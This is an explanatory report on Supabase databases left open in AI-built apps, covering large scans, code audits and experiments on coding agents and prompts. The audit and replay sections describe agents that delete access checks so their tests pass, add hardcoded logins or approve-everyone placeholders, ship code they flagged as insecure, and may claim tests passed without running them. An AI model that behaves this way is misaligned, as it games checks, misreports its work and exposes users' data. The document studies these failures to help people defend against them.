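On September 23, 2026, the security company UpGuard published a scan of about 300,000 websites that showed signs of using Supabase. According to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a product page from Abbi Labs, which sells app scans, the sites came from BuiltWith, a catalog of the technology behind websites, and the Chrome UX Report, Google's public data on sites that Chrome users visit. UpGuard tested whether anyone with a site's public client key could read a users table, which many apps have. If there wasn't one, it could sometimes test another table. It found a readable table in 16,326 databases, or about 5.4% of the sites.

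UpGuard mostly looked at table structures and field names in these databases rather than downloading them all, according to Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The researchers found signs of personal data in 9,104 databases, which is 56% of the readable databases and 3% of all the sites. A smaller share had fields for passwords or login tokens, and a few had fields that looked like card details. A field named "email" shows what the developer meant to store, but the table might contain only test entries.

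UpGuard's researchers examined several databases more closely and found real people's data in them. A parking service exposed the phone numbers, license plates and visit histories of more than 100,000 customers. A service that receives one-time login codes exposed more than 100,000 text messages, some of them private conversations. A relocation service exposed nearly 5,000 customer records, which included 884 passwords in plain text. UpGuard notified the owners wherever it confirmed a serious exposure.

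The true number of open databases is probably higher, because UpGuard tried so few tables in each. If the clinic had protected its users table but left its appointments table open, the scan would have missed the open table.

### Crissy Field's scan of Lovable apps

In November 2026, the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the German newspaper Handelsblatt published a scan of only Lovable apps. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026. The firm examined the 34,545 that stored data in Supabase. Of these, 24,664 (71%) sent database records to the browser when the page first loaded, without a login. The records included email addresses on 7,403 sites (21% of the 34,545).

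Blogs and shops have to send their posts and products to every visitor, so the 71% is not a failure rate. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) nevertheless describes all 24,664 sites as having open databases. The figure for email addresses is closer to a count of leaks, but Crissy Field warns that some of the addresses are public contacts or test data. It also says that its sample doesn't represent all Lovable apps. A web archive is less likely to include an internal tool that no other page links to.

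Many of the exposures were serious. The firm found more than 80,000 profiles from one forum, over 200,000 chat messages, more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails from a company to its customers. It made further read-only requests with the same public key but did not download whole databases, so the affected collections may be larger. Handelsblatt reported that thieves could have exploited the exposure for at least a year, but this does not show that anyone did.

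Press reports differ on how many of these apps leaked. Dobler (2026), in *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen*, leads with the 7,403 sites, while Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, puts the number at roughly 4,000. According to Ganglani, the lower number comes from a classifier, a program that marked apps as privacy-sensitive if its confidence was at least 85%.

Ganglani writes that these apps make up 15.9% of all Lovable apps using Supabase, but that would be about 5,500 apps. The percentage fits the 24,664 sites that sent records, because 15.9% of those is 3,922. The three counts look very different depending on which total they are compared with:

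| Sites | Share of all 159,041 projects | Share of the 34,545 using Supabase | Share of the 24,664 that sent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent any records: 24,664 | 16% | 71% | 100% |
| Sent email addresses: 7,403 | 5% | 21% | 30% |
| Marked privacy-sensitive: about 4,000 | 2% | 11% | 16% |

The first column of percentages understates the problem because Crissy Field did not test the other 124,496 projects. Some of them may use the database feature Lovable introduced in late 2025, which Crissy Field left out.

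The figure of 4,000 is therefore the number of apps whose exposed data a program judged to be sensitive. It leaves out sites that show only a contact address, but it isn't a count of leaks confirmed by a person. The program's 85% confidence threshold doesn't mean it was right 85% of the time. Measuring its accuracy would require checking a random sample by hand.

Ganglani blames the exposure on row-level security that nobody turned on. Crissy Field describes recurring access-control errors in the apps' database connections, but withholds the details to avoid showing how to exploit them. Some of the apps may well have had row-level security on, but with policies that admitted everyone.

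### Smaller scans

Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports that the company crawled 65,643 addresses and scanned 1,072 apps that used Supabase. The 98% covers security issues of every kind, so it is a poor measure of access-control flaws. The share of apps with critical flaws, 16% (about 170), is a better guide, though a critical flaw isn't necessarily an open table. Symbiotic Security collected the apps by loading candidate pages and looking for traces of particular app builders. It also ran a general search for Supabase sites, so some of the apps may not have been built with an AI tool.

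Xyborg, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, described a scan of 20,052 addresses from five directories where independent developers announce new products. The scan found exposures on 2,217 domains, about 11%. That total seems to combine open tables with service keys left in browser code. A leaked service key is worse than an open table because it gives access to every table. Some of the addresses belong to products that never used Supabase, so the rate among those that did would be higher.

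The highest rate of open databases comes from Germany. According to Cornelißen, Christopher Helm examined 670 German websites in May 2026 and found almost half of their Supabase databases open. The sample is small, and the rate applies only to the sites that had a Supabase database.

Particle.news' *Audits Expose Widespread Flaws in Vibe‑Coded Apps as Safety Tooling Ramps Up* describes a scan of 5,600 published apps made with AI tools, run by the security company Escape. Escape reported more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities and estimated that about one app in three had a serious flaw. The estimate may come from dividing 2,000 by 5,600, which gives 36%. If so, it is too high, because a single app can have several vulnerabilities.

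### Why the rates differ

The table compares the scans that counted something close to exposed data, and also includes Palmer and Low's 2025 scan of Lovable's showcase.

| Scan | Apps tested | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | A readable table | 5% |
| Palmer and Low | 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | An inadequately protected endpoint | 10% |
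| xyborg | 20,052 newly launched products | An open table or a leaked key | 11% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 apps using Supabase | A critical flaw of any kind | 16% |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Email addresses sent without a login | 21% |
| Crissy Field | The same 34,545 projects | Any record sent without a login | 71% |

The clinic could pass or fail these tests without any change in how well it protects its patients. Suppose its database has a table of users, a table of appointments and some public information. The table below shows how four versions of its site would do on the tests.

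| The clinic's site | Crissy Field: any record | Crissy Field: email addresses | UpGuard: readable table | Patients' data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home page shows opening hours, private tables closed | Counted | Not counted | Not counted | No |
| Home page lists doctors' work emails, private tables closed | Counted | Counted | Not counted | No |
| Home page is a login form, users table open | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Yes |
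| Home page is a login form, appointments table open | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Yes |

Crissy Field's tests would flag the two safe sites and miss the two dangerous ones, because a page with only a login form sends no records when it loads. UpGuard's test would get three of the four right. Because errors can raise or lower the count, neither firm's rate is a reliable upper or lower limit on the share of apps that leak.

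The large scans also viewed each app as an anonymous visitor, so they could not detect missing ownership checks. SoftwareSeni's *91.5 percent of vibe coded apps have vulnerabilities* calls missing ownership checks the most common access-control flaw in vibe-coded apps, but says automated scans often miss them. If scans do miss them, nobody has a good count, so the ranking is partly guesswork.

Adding the totals would count some apps twice, since a Lovable app with an open users table could appear in both UpGuard's scan and Crissy Field's. The assets Red Access reported to Axios don't belong in the sum, because the firm counted publicly accessible apps without testing the databases behind them. UpGuard's count of 9,104 databases is probably the best single figure for live apps that expose personal data, if the field names are a fair guide to the contents.

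### Open databases before AI app builders

Lovable responded to Crissy Field by calling the exposure an industry-wide problem. UpGuard's results fit that description, because its sample was not limited to Lovable or to AI-built apps. Reports on the scan differ about the role of AI. Antipov attributes the exposure to faulty settings in apps, including some that developers built with AI assistants. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, writes that the researchers blame apps designed by AI coding agents. Neither writer says how many of the 16,326 were AI-built apps.

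Even that number would not be enough. Suppose that half of the open databases, 8,163, belonged to AI-built apps. Whether AI looks better or worse than other ways of building an app then depends on how many of the 300,000 sites were AI-built:

| AI-built share of all sites | Open databases among AI-built sites | Open databases among other sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
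| 80% | 3.4% | 13.6% |

Developers were leaving databases open well before AI could build a whole app. In 2021, Check Point Research's *Mobile app developers misconfiguration of third party services* described mobile apps that exposed the personal data of more than 100 million people. One taxi app with over 50,000 installations let outsiders read chats between drivers and passengers, along with passengers' names, phone numbers and locations. Most of the apps also let outsiders change data.

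The roughly 900 applications found in the 2024 Firebase scan that Willison described held an average of nearly 140,000 unprotected records each, so many were well past the prototype stage. The scan came 11 months before Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. Some of the developers may have used a completion tool, but people presumably designed the apps and chose their settings. The researchers scanned more than five million domains, most of which probably did not use Firebase, so their count can't be turned into a failure rate to compare with UpGuard's 5.4%.

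These cases show that the fault doesn't require AI, and they point to other causes. Stamos's objection in Semafor to direct database access applies equally to human programmers, and Supabase's old automatic grants affected them too. An AI tool could still make the fault more common, for example by leaving out a line that most programmers remember.

AI could also increase the number of exposed apps without making any one app less safe. If 5% of apps have an open table, raising the number of apps from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the number of open ones from 500 to 5,000. Axios makes a similar point about companies, where AI tools let employees with no engineering or security training publish internal software, often without oversight. Crissy Field's 159,041 projects, all from one app builder and one web archive, suggest this growth in volume is large. Growth seems the better-supported explanation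 for the number of exposed apps, because it doesn't depend on a difference in quality, which the scans did not measure.

### Comparisons with human-written code

To show that AI writes worse access control than people do, a study has to examine code written by each and report authorization results separately. Few studies have done so. Barrak and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written infrastructure code but didn't cover permissions.

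CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 470 GitHub pull requests. According to Particle.news, the AI-written ones had about 1.7 times as many issues as the human-written ones, and security vulnerabilities were "up to 2.74 times" as common. CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) gives 2.74 as the ratio for cross-site scripting and 1.91 as the ratio for insecure object references, which correspond to missing ownership checks.

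That last ratio is the most direct evidence that AI-written code has more authorization faults, but it is weak. The sample had 320 AI-assisted pull requests and only 150 human ones, so the count for any one type of flaw may be small. An automated reviewer identified the issues, and ownership checks are hard for such tools to judge. The comparison was also per pull request, so if the AI-assisted ones contained more code, they would have had more issues even at the same error rate per line. The ratio could also be too low, because programmers may use AI without disclosing it, and AI code in the human group would make the difference look smaller.

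Apiiro, another security company, reported in *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) that privilege escalation paths had risen by 322%, to 4.2 times their previous level, as developers at large companies took up AI assistants. Such a path lets a user gain rights they should not have, as when the clinic's patient edits their own role. Apiiro also found that developers with AI assistants produced three to four times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as others. If Apiiro counted all paths rather than paths per commit, most of the increase could be due to the larger volume of code.

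For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks, and the code failed a security test in 45% of cases. People often quote this figure as the share of AI-generated code that is insecure. The tasks covered SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection (planting false entries in a program's logs) and weak cryptography, but none tested whether a program checks who may read a record. Tenzai's results suggest that a model's score on such tasks may not predict its performance on access control. Veracode also tested only models, so it gives no human rate to compare with the 45%. SoftwareSeni quotes an unrelated 45% from another company, ShipSafe, for the share of AI-generated code repositories that have secrets written into the code.

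### What comparison would settle the question

A convincing experiment would give the same written app descriptions to programmers working without AI, programmers using an AI assistant, and people with no programming experience using an app builder. All would use the same database service and default settings. Testers who did not know who had built each app would try every operation as a stranger, two different patients and a receptionist, and compare the results with the written access rules.

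The experiment would have to be much larger than the tests of coding agents so far. Suppose that 5% of human-built apps and 10% of AI-built apps have an open table. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of apps needed in each group is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)^2
  = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0900) / 0.0025
  ≈ 431
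```

Here p1 and p2 are the two failure rates, 0.05 and 0.10. Tenzai had 15 apps and Theori had 28. Paying programmers to build 431 apps would be expensive. Counting faults by route would give more data per app, but mistakes in the same app tend to be correlated, so researchers would learn less from 100 routes in one app than from one route in each of 100 apps.

Studying live apps would take less work. UpGuard, for example, could apply its test to AI-built and other sites of similar age, size and purpose. But the two groups would be hard to tell apart. AI app builders often leave recognizable traces in a page, but code that a programmer wrote with Claude Code or Cursor may leave none. Many AI-assisted apps would therefore end up in the comparison group and hide part of any difference.

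Researchers would also have to decide what AI is replacing. Without an AI app builder, the clinic's manager might hire a programmer, buy ready-made booking software or keep using a paper diary. An AI-built app could be as safe as the programmer's and less safe than software that a specialist company maintains, and unlike the diary, it could be exposed to the internet. The experiment above compares only people who build an app, so it can't measure the risk from apps that nobody would otherwise have made.

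Supabase's default settings may also have caused some of the exposure, and a recent change to them offers a partial test. Antipov reports that on May 30, 2026, the company began phasing out automatic access to new tables in new projects. If open tables become rare in those projects whether or not AI wrote the code, the old default was probably responsible for much of the exposure. If they stay common, developers and AI tools must be opening the tables themselves.

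## Why assistants leave access open, and what prompts change

Deng and colleagues studied how access checks come to be missing from AI-built apps. Scans of live apps count open databases but can't show this, so the researchers read the apps' code and change history. They then had an agent repeat some of the changes under different prompts.

### An audit of 200 deployed apps

The researchers searched GitHub for files that Claude Code and Lovable leave in projects. They kept the projects that AI had started and mostly written, which left 9,041 repositories. About 96% were web apps, and 984 of those had a working public address. The median project's first and last changes were just over eight days apart, so there was little time for anyone to review the code.

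The researchers randomly sampled 200 of the deployed web apps. AI agents audited the code, and two authors checked the results, counting a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the apps (91%) had at least one.

Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the apps. They made up 28.6% of the total, about the same share that Theori found in Gnuboard7. They were also more serious than average, with 79% rated critical or high, compared with 66% of all vulnerabilities. About three quarters were in server code, and most of the rest were in browser code.

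The 64% is far higher than the 5% of Supabase sites where UpGuard found a readable table, but a code audit can also catch missing ownership checks, which UpGuard's scan could not detect. The samples also differ, since every audited app had public source code, which many businesses would not allow.

The audit probably did not miss many flaws. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing the agents' reports, and the agents had already caught every flaw the researchers found. The agents also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a practice app.

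### Eight ways to lose a check

For each vulnerability, two researchers read the faulty code, the changes that introduced it and any nearby comments, then described how it had arisen. They identified eight failure modes in three classes. Knowledge defects occur when the agent misses a security need or gets it wrong. Objective defects occur when it puts a quick working result first, and memory defects when it loses track of an earlier decision.

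| Class | Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | How it might look at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | 658 (55.5%) | Nobody said that patients must not open each other's bookings, so the route has no ownership check |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | 72 (6.1%) | The tool saves a backup of the bookings in the project folder, and the manager publishes the folder |
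| Knowledge | Hallucination | 13 (1.1%) | The check calls a function that doesn't exist, and the app ignores the error |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | 9 (0.8%) | The manager asks for a staff page that opens without a password |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | 174 (14.7%) | A placeholder check approves everyone so that the first demonstration runs smoothly |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | 100 (8.4%) | Receptionists get an error, so the tool removes the role check |
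| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | 110 (9.3%) | New routes require a login, but old ones don't |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | 50 (4.2%) | A comment says to add the role check later, and nobody does |

The counts cover every kind of vulnerability, not just access control. Hidden security rules, which are requirements a safe app has to meet but the user never stated, account for more than all the other modes combined. They most often led to broken access control and injection.

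Incomplete change propagation is easiest to see in code. In one audited app, an agent wrote a function that rejects requests without a valid API key, and attached it to a new group of routes. Eleven older handlers stayed open. The clinic's version might be:

```
app.use("/api/v2", requireLogin, newRoutes);
app.get("/api/appointments", listAppointments);
app.post("/api/appointments/cancel", cancelAppointment);
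```

The first line requires a login for every address that starts with `/api/v2`. The two older handlers have other addresses, so a stranger can still list and cancel bookings. A safer arrangement puts one line above all the private routes:

```
app.use("/api", requireLogin);
```

Every handler below that line now requires a login, including any added later. The login route has to come above it, or nobody could log in. Each handler still needs its own ownership or role check.

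The same failure can also happen in reverse, when an agent adds a new route without a check used everywhere else in the app.

Some of the objective defects were deliberate shortcuts. One agent worked around an error in Supabase's login system by adding a second login route with a hardcoded username and password. In another app, the sign-in route looked up the user by email address, and a comment said to add the password check once the users table had a password column. The developers forgot the check and deployed the app without it, so anyone could log in as another user with just that user's email address.

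### Open access passes the agent's tests

An agent keeps correcting its code until the requested feature works. But a request such as "let patients cancel appointments" tells it what the app should do and only hints at who may do it. Suppose the agent considers three versions of the cancel function:

| Version | Patient cancels own booking | Receptionist cancels a patient's booking | Patient cancels someone else's booking |
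|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Works | Works | Works |
| Owner only | Works | Fails | Refused |
| Owner or receptionist | Works | Works | Refused |

The first two columns of results cover features that somebody wants, so an agent is likely to test them. The version with no check passes both tests. The owner-only version is much safer but fails one of them, and the quickest way to make that test pass is to delete the check. The open version and the correct one differ only in the last column, and nothing in the request calls for that test.

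*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* gives much the same explanation, that generation rewards code which runs and meets the literal request. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *SecureVibe*. They read the step-by-step records of two agents adding features to existing projects in the SusVibes benchmark. One ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller model that writes less secure code. The Qwen agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for security needs that the request didn't state, and it tended to stop once the functional tests passed.

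The researchers also compared the two agents task by task, on tasks where both had produced working code. The more an agent outdid the other in planning for the relevant risk, the more secure its code tended to be, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For testing, the correlation was only 0.19. A correlation can't show that planning caused the difference, since a better model may be better at both planning and writing secure code. But the researchers also trained Qwen on two sets of about 1,650 examples each. Qwen produced more programs that were both working and secure when its training set included some examples of security planning and test writing.

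Existing code can also lead an agent to omit a check. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) had five agents fill in a missing piece of a C or C++ project and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. All five wrote much less secure code when the similar code was insecure. Three agents that wrote web back ends were also affected by insecure neighboring apps. These tests didn't single out authorization, but the clinic could plausibly have the same problem. If its first ten handlers lack an ownership check, an agent that models the eleventh on them will probably omit it too.

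The user is unlikely to catch the omission. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed their code was more secure. That assistant was much weaker than current ones, so the result is better evidence of developers' overconfidence than of the security of code written with today's assistants.

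### Replaying 70 flaws

To learn what might prevent these vulnerabilities, Deng and colleagues selected 70 from their audit, covering every failure mode except hallucination. They restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature. Then they checked by hand whether the same vulnerability or a similar one had come back.

The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a standard agent harness and a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write. Seven other settings each changed one thing. One added a security skill, a set of written instructions and checks that the agent can load for a certain kind of task. None of the prompts revealed which flaw the researchers were looking for. The researchers ran each case three times in each of the eight settings, for a total of 1,680 runs.

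| Setting | Runs where the flaw returned (of 210) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Security skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

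A request for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, though it named no security rule. For hidden security rules, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. So in many of these cases the agent could already write the check but did so only when the prompt asked for production-ready code, which makes "knowledge defect" a slightly misleading name for the fault.

The detailed technical prompts had the opposite effect. The researchers concluded from the agent's records that it had followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. At the clinic, a short request might be "let patients cancel their appointments". A technical one might specify a DELETE route that takes a booking number, removes the row and returns code 204. The technical request is more precise, but it doesn't mention patients or whose appointments they are, so an agent could follow it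 exactly and let anyone cancel any booking.

The prompts in this setting gave technical instructions, not access rules, so this doesn't mean that detail itself is harmful. Specifying who may do what would probably have a different effect.

The stronger model did no better than the middle one overall. It did somewhat better on objective defects and somewhat worse on the other two classes, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The weaker model was clearly worse, so capability matters up to a point.

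How far can one trust the differences between settings? A rough check compares the gain from the production prompt with its standard error, a measure of how much the result might vary by chance:

```
difference                  = 25.7 − 11.0 ≈ 14.8 points
standard error, 210 runs    = √[(0.257×0.743 + 0.110×0.890) / 210] ≈ 3.7 points
standard error, 70 cases    = √[(0.257×0.743 + 0.110×0.890) / 70]  ≈ 6.4 points
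```

The second standard error is cautious because it counts the three attempts at each case as one. The gain is still more than twice this standard error. The increase under the technical prompt also passes this test, but the two-point gain from self-review does not. Andročec (2026) reports in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* that an earlier version of the paper used 360 runs. In that version, self-review ranked among the most effective prompts. Results for the individual failure modes are even less reliable, because some rest on only four cases.

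The outcome of a single attempt also depends partly on chance. In 22% of the combinations of case and setting, the three identical attempts did not all have the same outcome. A manager who gets a safe app could therefore get an unsafe one by making the same request again.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognized the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a recommendation. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes the same behavior, including a program with the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" A programmer who sees such a comment can act on it, but the clinic's manager never opens the code. Making agents fix the risks they acknowledge would address only about a fifth of the failures, because the agent's records held no such acknowledgment in the other 344 runs.

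The experiment doesn't show how often agents leave access open in new projects. All 70 tasks had already gone wrong once, so they may have been harder than average. The rates also pool all kinds of flaws, and broken access control may respond differently from, say, exposed passwords. No human programmers attempted the same tasks. The researchers scored only whether the flaw came back, so an agent that wrote a broken feature without the flaw would have counted as a success. This matters because other tests have found that security prompts can make code less functional.

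### Safer code that works less often

In BaxBench, Vero and colleagues tested two security prompts. The first was a one-sentence reminder to "follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities", which helped models that reason before they answer, but not the others. The second listed the particular weaknesses that the benchmark would test for, which an ordinary user could not know.

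Two later experiments tried intermediate guidance that fits the task but doesn't reveal the test. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, the paper that introduced SusVibes, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to name the likely weaknesses before it wrote any code. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a program selected written security requirements for each BaxBench task and gave them to the model. The table compares the results as percentages of all tasks.

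| Benchmark and model | Security guidance | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| | Agent names the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| | Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |
| BaxBench (28 tasks), Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 93% | 61% |
| | Requirements chosen for the task | 75% | 64% |
| | Prompt names the actual weaknesses | 96% | 82% |

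In both experiments, task-specific guidance only slightly increased the number of programs that both worked and were secure, and it noticeably reduced the number that worked. On SusVibes, five more of the 186 solutions were secure and 13 fewer worked. The agent listed about seven kinds of weakness per task, although the average task had about one, and still often missed the right one.

The BaxBench result looks better among only the programs that worked, where 86% withstood the attacks with the chosen requirements, up from 65%. But the two percentages cover different sets of programs, and in a direct comparison the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The requirements also came from a security manual that the paper's author had written.

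Some of the lost functionality on BaxBench may be harmless. The requirements caused failures in six tasks that had worked without them. Two were ordinary coding errors, and in the other four the program was stricter than the benchmark expected. One program, for instance, required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". A real clinic might prefer the stricter version. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), however, gives an example that would frustrate users. A model given security guidance correctly blocked an attack on a web header, but its check also rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages.

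An access rule can be too strict in the same way. An agent that has just read a page of security advice might restrict every booking to its owner and lock out the receptionists. The manager would then ask the agent to "fix the error", and it could loosen the rule too far.

Al Mamun and Uddin addressed both problems with a system that wrote a functional test and a security test before generating any code. It kept a repair only if one result improved and the other got no worse. These repairs raised the share of programs that passed both kinds of test by up to 6.7%, mostly by recovering lost functionality.

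Security guidance also works better when it is relevant to the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared guidance based on an analysis of each task with guidance about randomly chosen weaknesses. With the relevant guidance, 90.8% of one model's Python code was safe, compared with 40.1% with the random guidance. On BaxBench, the relevant guidance again improved security but modestly reduced the number of working programs.

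None of these experiments reports a separate effect on authorization. Zhao and colleagues give separate results for some access-control tasks, but only without the extra guidance. Across four fields of software, between 0% and 50% of working solutions were secure, and neither of the two models compared was consistently better. Each percentage probably covers very few solutions, and 50% may mean one out of two.

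The SusVibes and BaxBench results suggest one reason for optimism about access control. A prompt that named the actual weakness did best in both, and on BaxBench it did not reduce the number of working programs. BaxBench calls this prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every attack. The clinic's manager can't be expected to foresee log injection, but does know that patients must not see each other's visits and can say so in the prompt.

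### A security paragraph in every prompt

Some developers add the same block of security rules to every request, often through a rules file that the agent harness includes automatically. Andročec has tested the effect of such a block twice, first in a small study with manual checks of access control, then in a much larger one that used only automated scanners to examine the apps.

In the first, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 wrote six apps twice, once from a plain description and once with a section of security requirements added. The section told the agent to authorize access to each resource per user and to deny by default. Andročec scanned the 12 apps and also tried by hand to reach other users' records, change prices and forge login tokens. The plain versions had 51 confirmed findings, including all 13 rated critical or high, and the versions with security requirements had 24. The security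 section reduced missing access control, among other faults.

Only manual testing found the most serious flaw in the study, which let anyone forge another user's login token in a task manager. This is a good argument for manual testing. But each version was generated only once, and one person judged every finding, so some of the difference could be due to luck.

In the second experiment, Claude Code and Codex each built 100 apps from plain descriptions, then the same 100 with a fixed security paragraph added. The paragraph required, among other things, proper access control "so users can act only on their own resources". Across the 400 apps, those built with the paragraph had about 35% fewer findings, and the reduction was similar for both tools.

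We can learn little from that 35% about who can read the data. Most of the improvement was in things a scanner can detect from outside, such as missing security headers, cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. Since scanners seldom test ownership, the assistant could ignore the sentence on access control and the app would still show the full improvement. The reduction also seemed to be smaller in complex apps, where access rules are harder. It was about 40% in the two simpler groups and between 26% and 30% in the two more complex ones, though Andročec regards this trend as weak evidence.

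The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the apps used, and known high-severity flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. In the apps' own code, high-severity findings fell from 103 to 54. A few packages accounted for most of the new package flaws, and safer alternatives existed, so a rules file could name the packages to use.

The agents also added logins that nobody had requested. Twenty descriptions of apps written in JavaScript for Node.js mentioned no users or accounts. With the security paragraph, 36 of the 38 apps built from these descriptions included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of 38 without it. A login is useless in a unit converter, but it might have kept 60 patients' details private in the clinic's waiting list, which the manager described without asking for one. Agents can't tell these two apps apart from a general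 rule, but they could from a sentence about what data the app holds and who will use it.

### Writing the access rules into the request

A skill can do more than a fixed paragraph because it can include procedures as well as rules, and its author can write it for one platform, as Supabase has done. In the replay experiment, the general security skill cut incomplete change propagation from four runs in 30 to one, but forgotten obligations returned in six of 21 runs with or without it. Those numbers are small, but the difference makes sense. An agent using a checklist to confirm that every route has a login check will find the old handlers, but it may never reopen the file that contains a note to finish something later.

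Assistants can leave a rule out of the code even when the user states it, as BackendForge and Tenzai's test showed. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's test, the model omitted ownership conditions, and it also left out the condition from 44% of the rules that depended on a record's status. For example, a clinic might have a rule that patients can cancel only visits that have not yet taken place.

For the clinic, these findings suggest a request that states the access rules and also asks for proof that the app follows them:

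```
Build this for production use with real patients' data.
Patients may read and cancel only their own bookings.
Receptionists may read and cancel any booking.
Refuse everything else, on existing routes as well as new ones.
Test every route as a logged-out visitor, as a second patient
and as a receptionist. Do not finish while any result is wrong.
```

The first line uses the simplest change that worked in the replay experiment. The next two state rules that had been hidden, and the fourth is a request for default deny that also covers the older handlers. The tests give the agent a reason to keep its checks, because removing one would now cause a failure. Including the receptionist among the testers guards against rules that are too strict.

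This exact wording is untested, and a prompt can't guarantee that the agent will run the tests or report the results correctly. Deng and colleagues recommend making the agent harness responsible instead. If an agent notes a security risk, the harness would block it from finishing until it has fixed the problem, so the warning isn't left in a comment that the manager will never read.

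## Finding and repairing faulty access rules

An agent can report that its tests passed even if it never ran them, so the clinic needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's report. It could scan the code for known mistakes, inspect the database settings, try the app as different users, or have a language model read the code. Each method misses faults that another would find.

### Scanners that match code patterns

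A static scanner checks source code against a set of rules without running it. This works well for SQL injection because the dangerous pattern is the same in every program: text from a request reaches a database query in a form that can change the query. Missing ownership checks have no such common pattern. The clinic's handler requires a login, looks up a booking by number and returns it. That would be correct in an app where all users share one calendar, but it is a flaw at the clinic because bookings belong to patients, and the scanner's rules don't include that fact.

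Scanners have some authorization rules, but these mostly test whether a route has a standard login or permission check. *ABSENTIA* reports a trial of two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 known access-control flaws in open-source apps. Both missed all 30. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings, but only 66 concerned the right part of the code, and none described the flaw.

In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran scanners on vulnerable code and on the same code after its developers had fixed it. On average across projects, Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the fixed ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence that the flaw was present. CodeQL flagged none, but it had no query for ownership checks in the languages they tested.

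### Checks of the database settings

Supabase's Security Advisor inspects the live database instead of the code. According to Supabase's *Advisors*, it reports an error if row-level security is off on a table in the "public" schema, if a view bypasses row-level security, or if a policy relies on user metadata, which users can edit. It also points out policies that have no effect because row-level security is off.

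According to the documentation, the Advisor also warns about always-true conditions such as `using (true)`, including in policies that only allow reading. Neon's *Data API Advisors*, the equivalent at another PostgreSQL host, skips read-only policies in this check because developers often use them for data meant to be public. React Doctor's *supabase rls policy risk* rule, which scans SQL files, makes the same exception. So neither of these two checks would flag the clinic's open read policy on appointments.

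A slightly different policy would get past the always-true check in all three tools:

```
create policy "Users can view appointments"
on appointments for select to authenticated
using (auth.uid() is not null);
```

Every logged-in user meets this condition, so each patient gets all 1,000 rows. But the condition is false for visitors who aren't logged in, so it is not always true, and it matches none of the patterns in Supabase's documentation. The tool pgrls comes closer to catching such faults. It flags a table with a column such as `owner_id` if no policy uses that column. It marks the finding as information only, because the developer may have meant users to share the data.

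Configuration checks also raise false alarms. Supabase's Advisor warns when several permissive policies cover the same role and operation. It flags the leftover open policy and the owner policy, but also the clinic's correct pair of policies, one for patients and one for receptionists.

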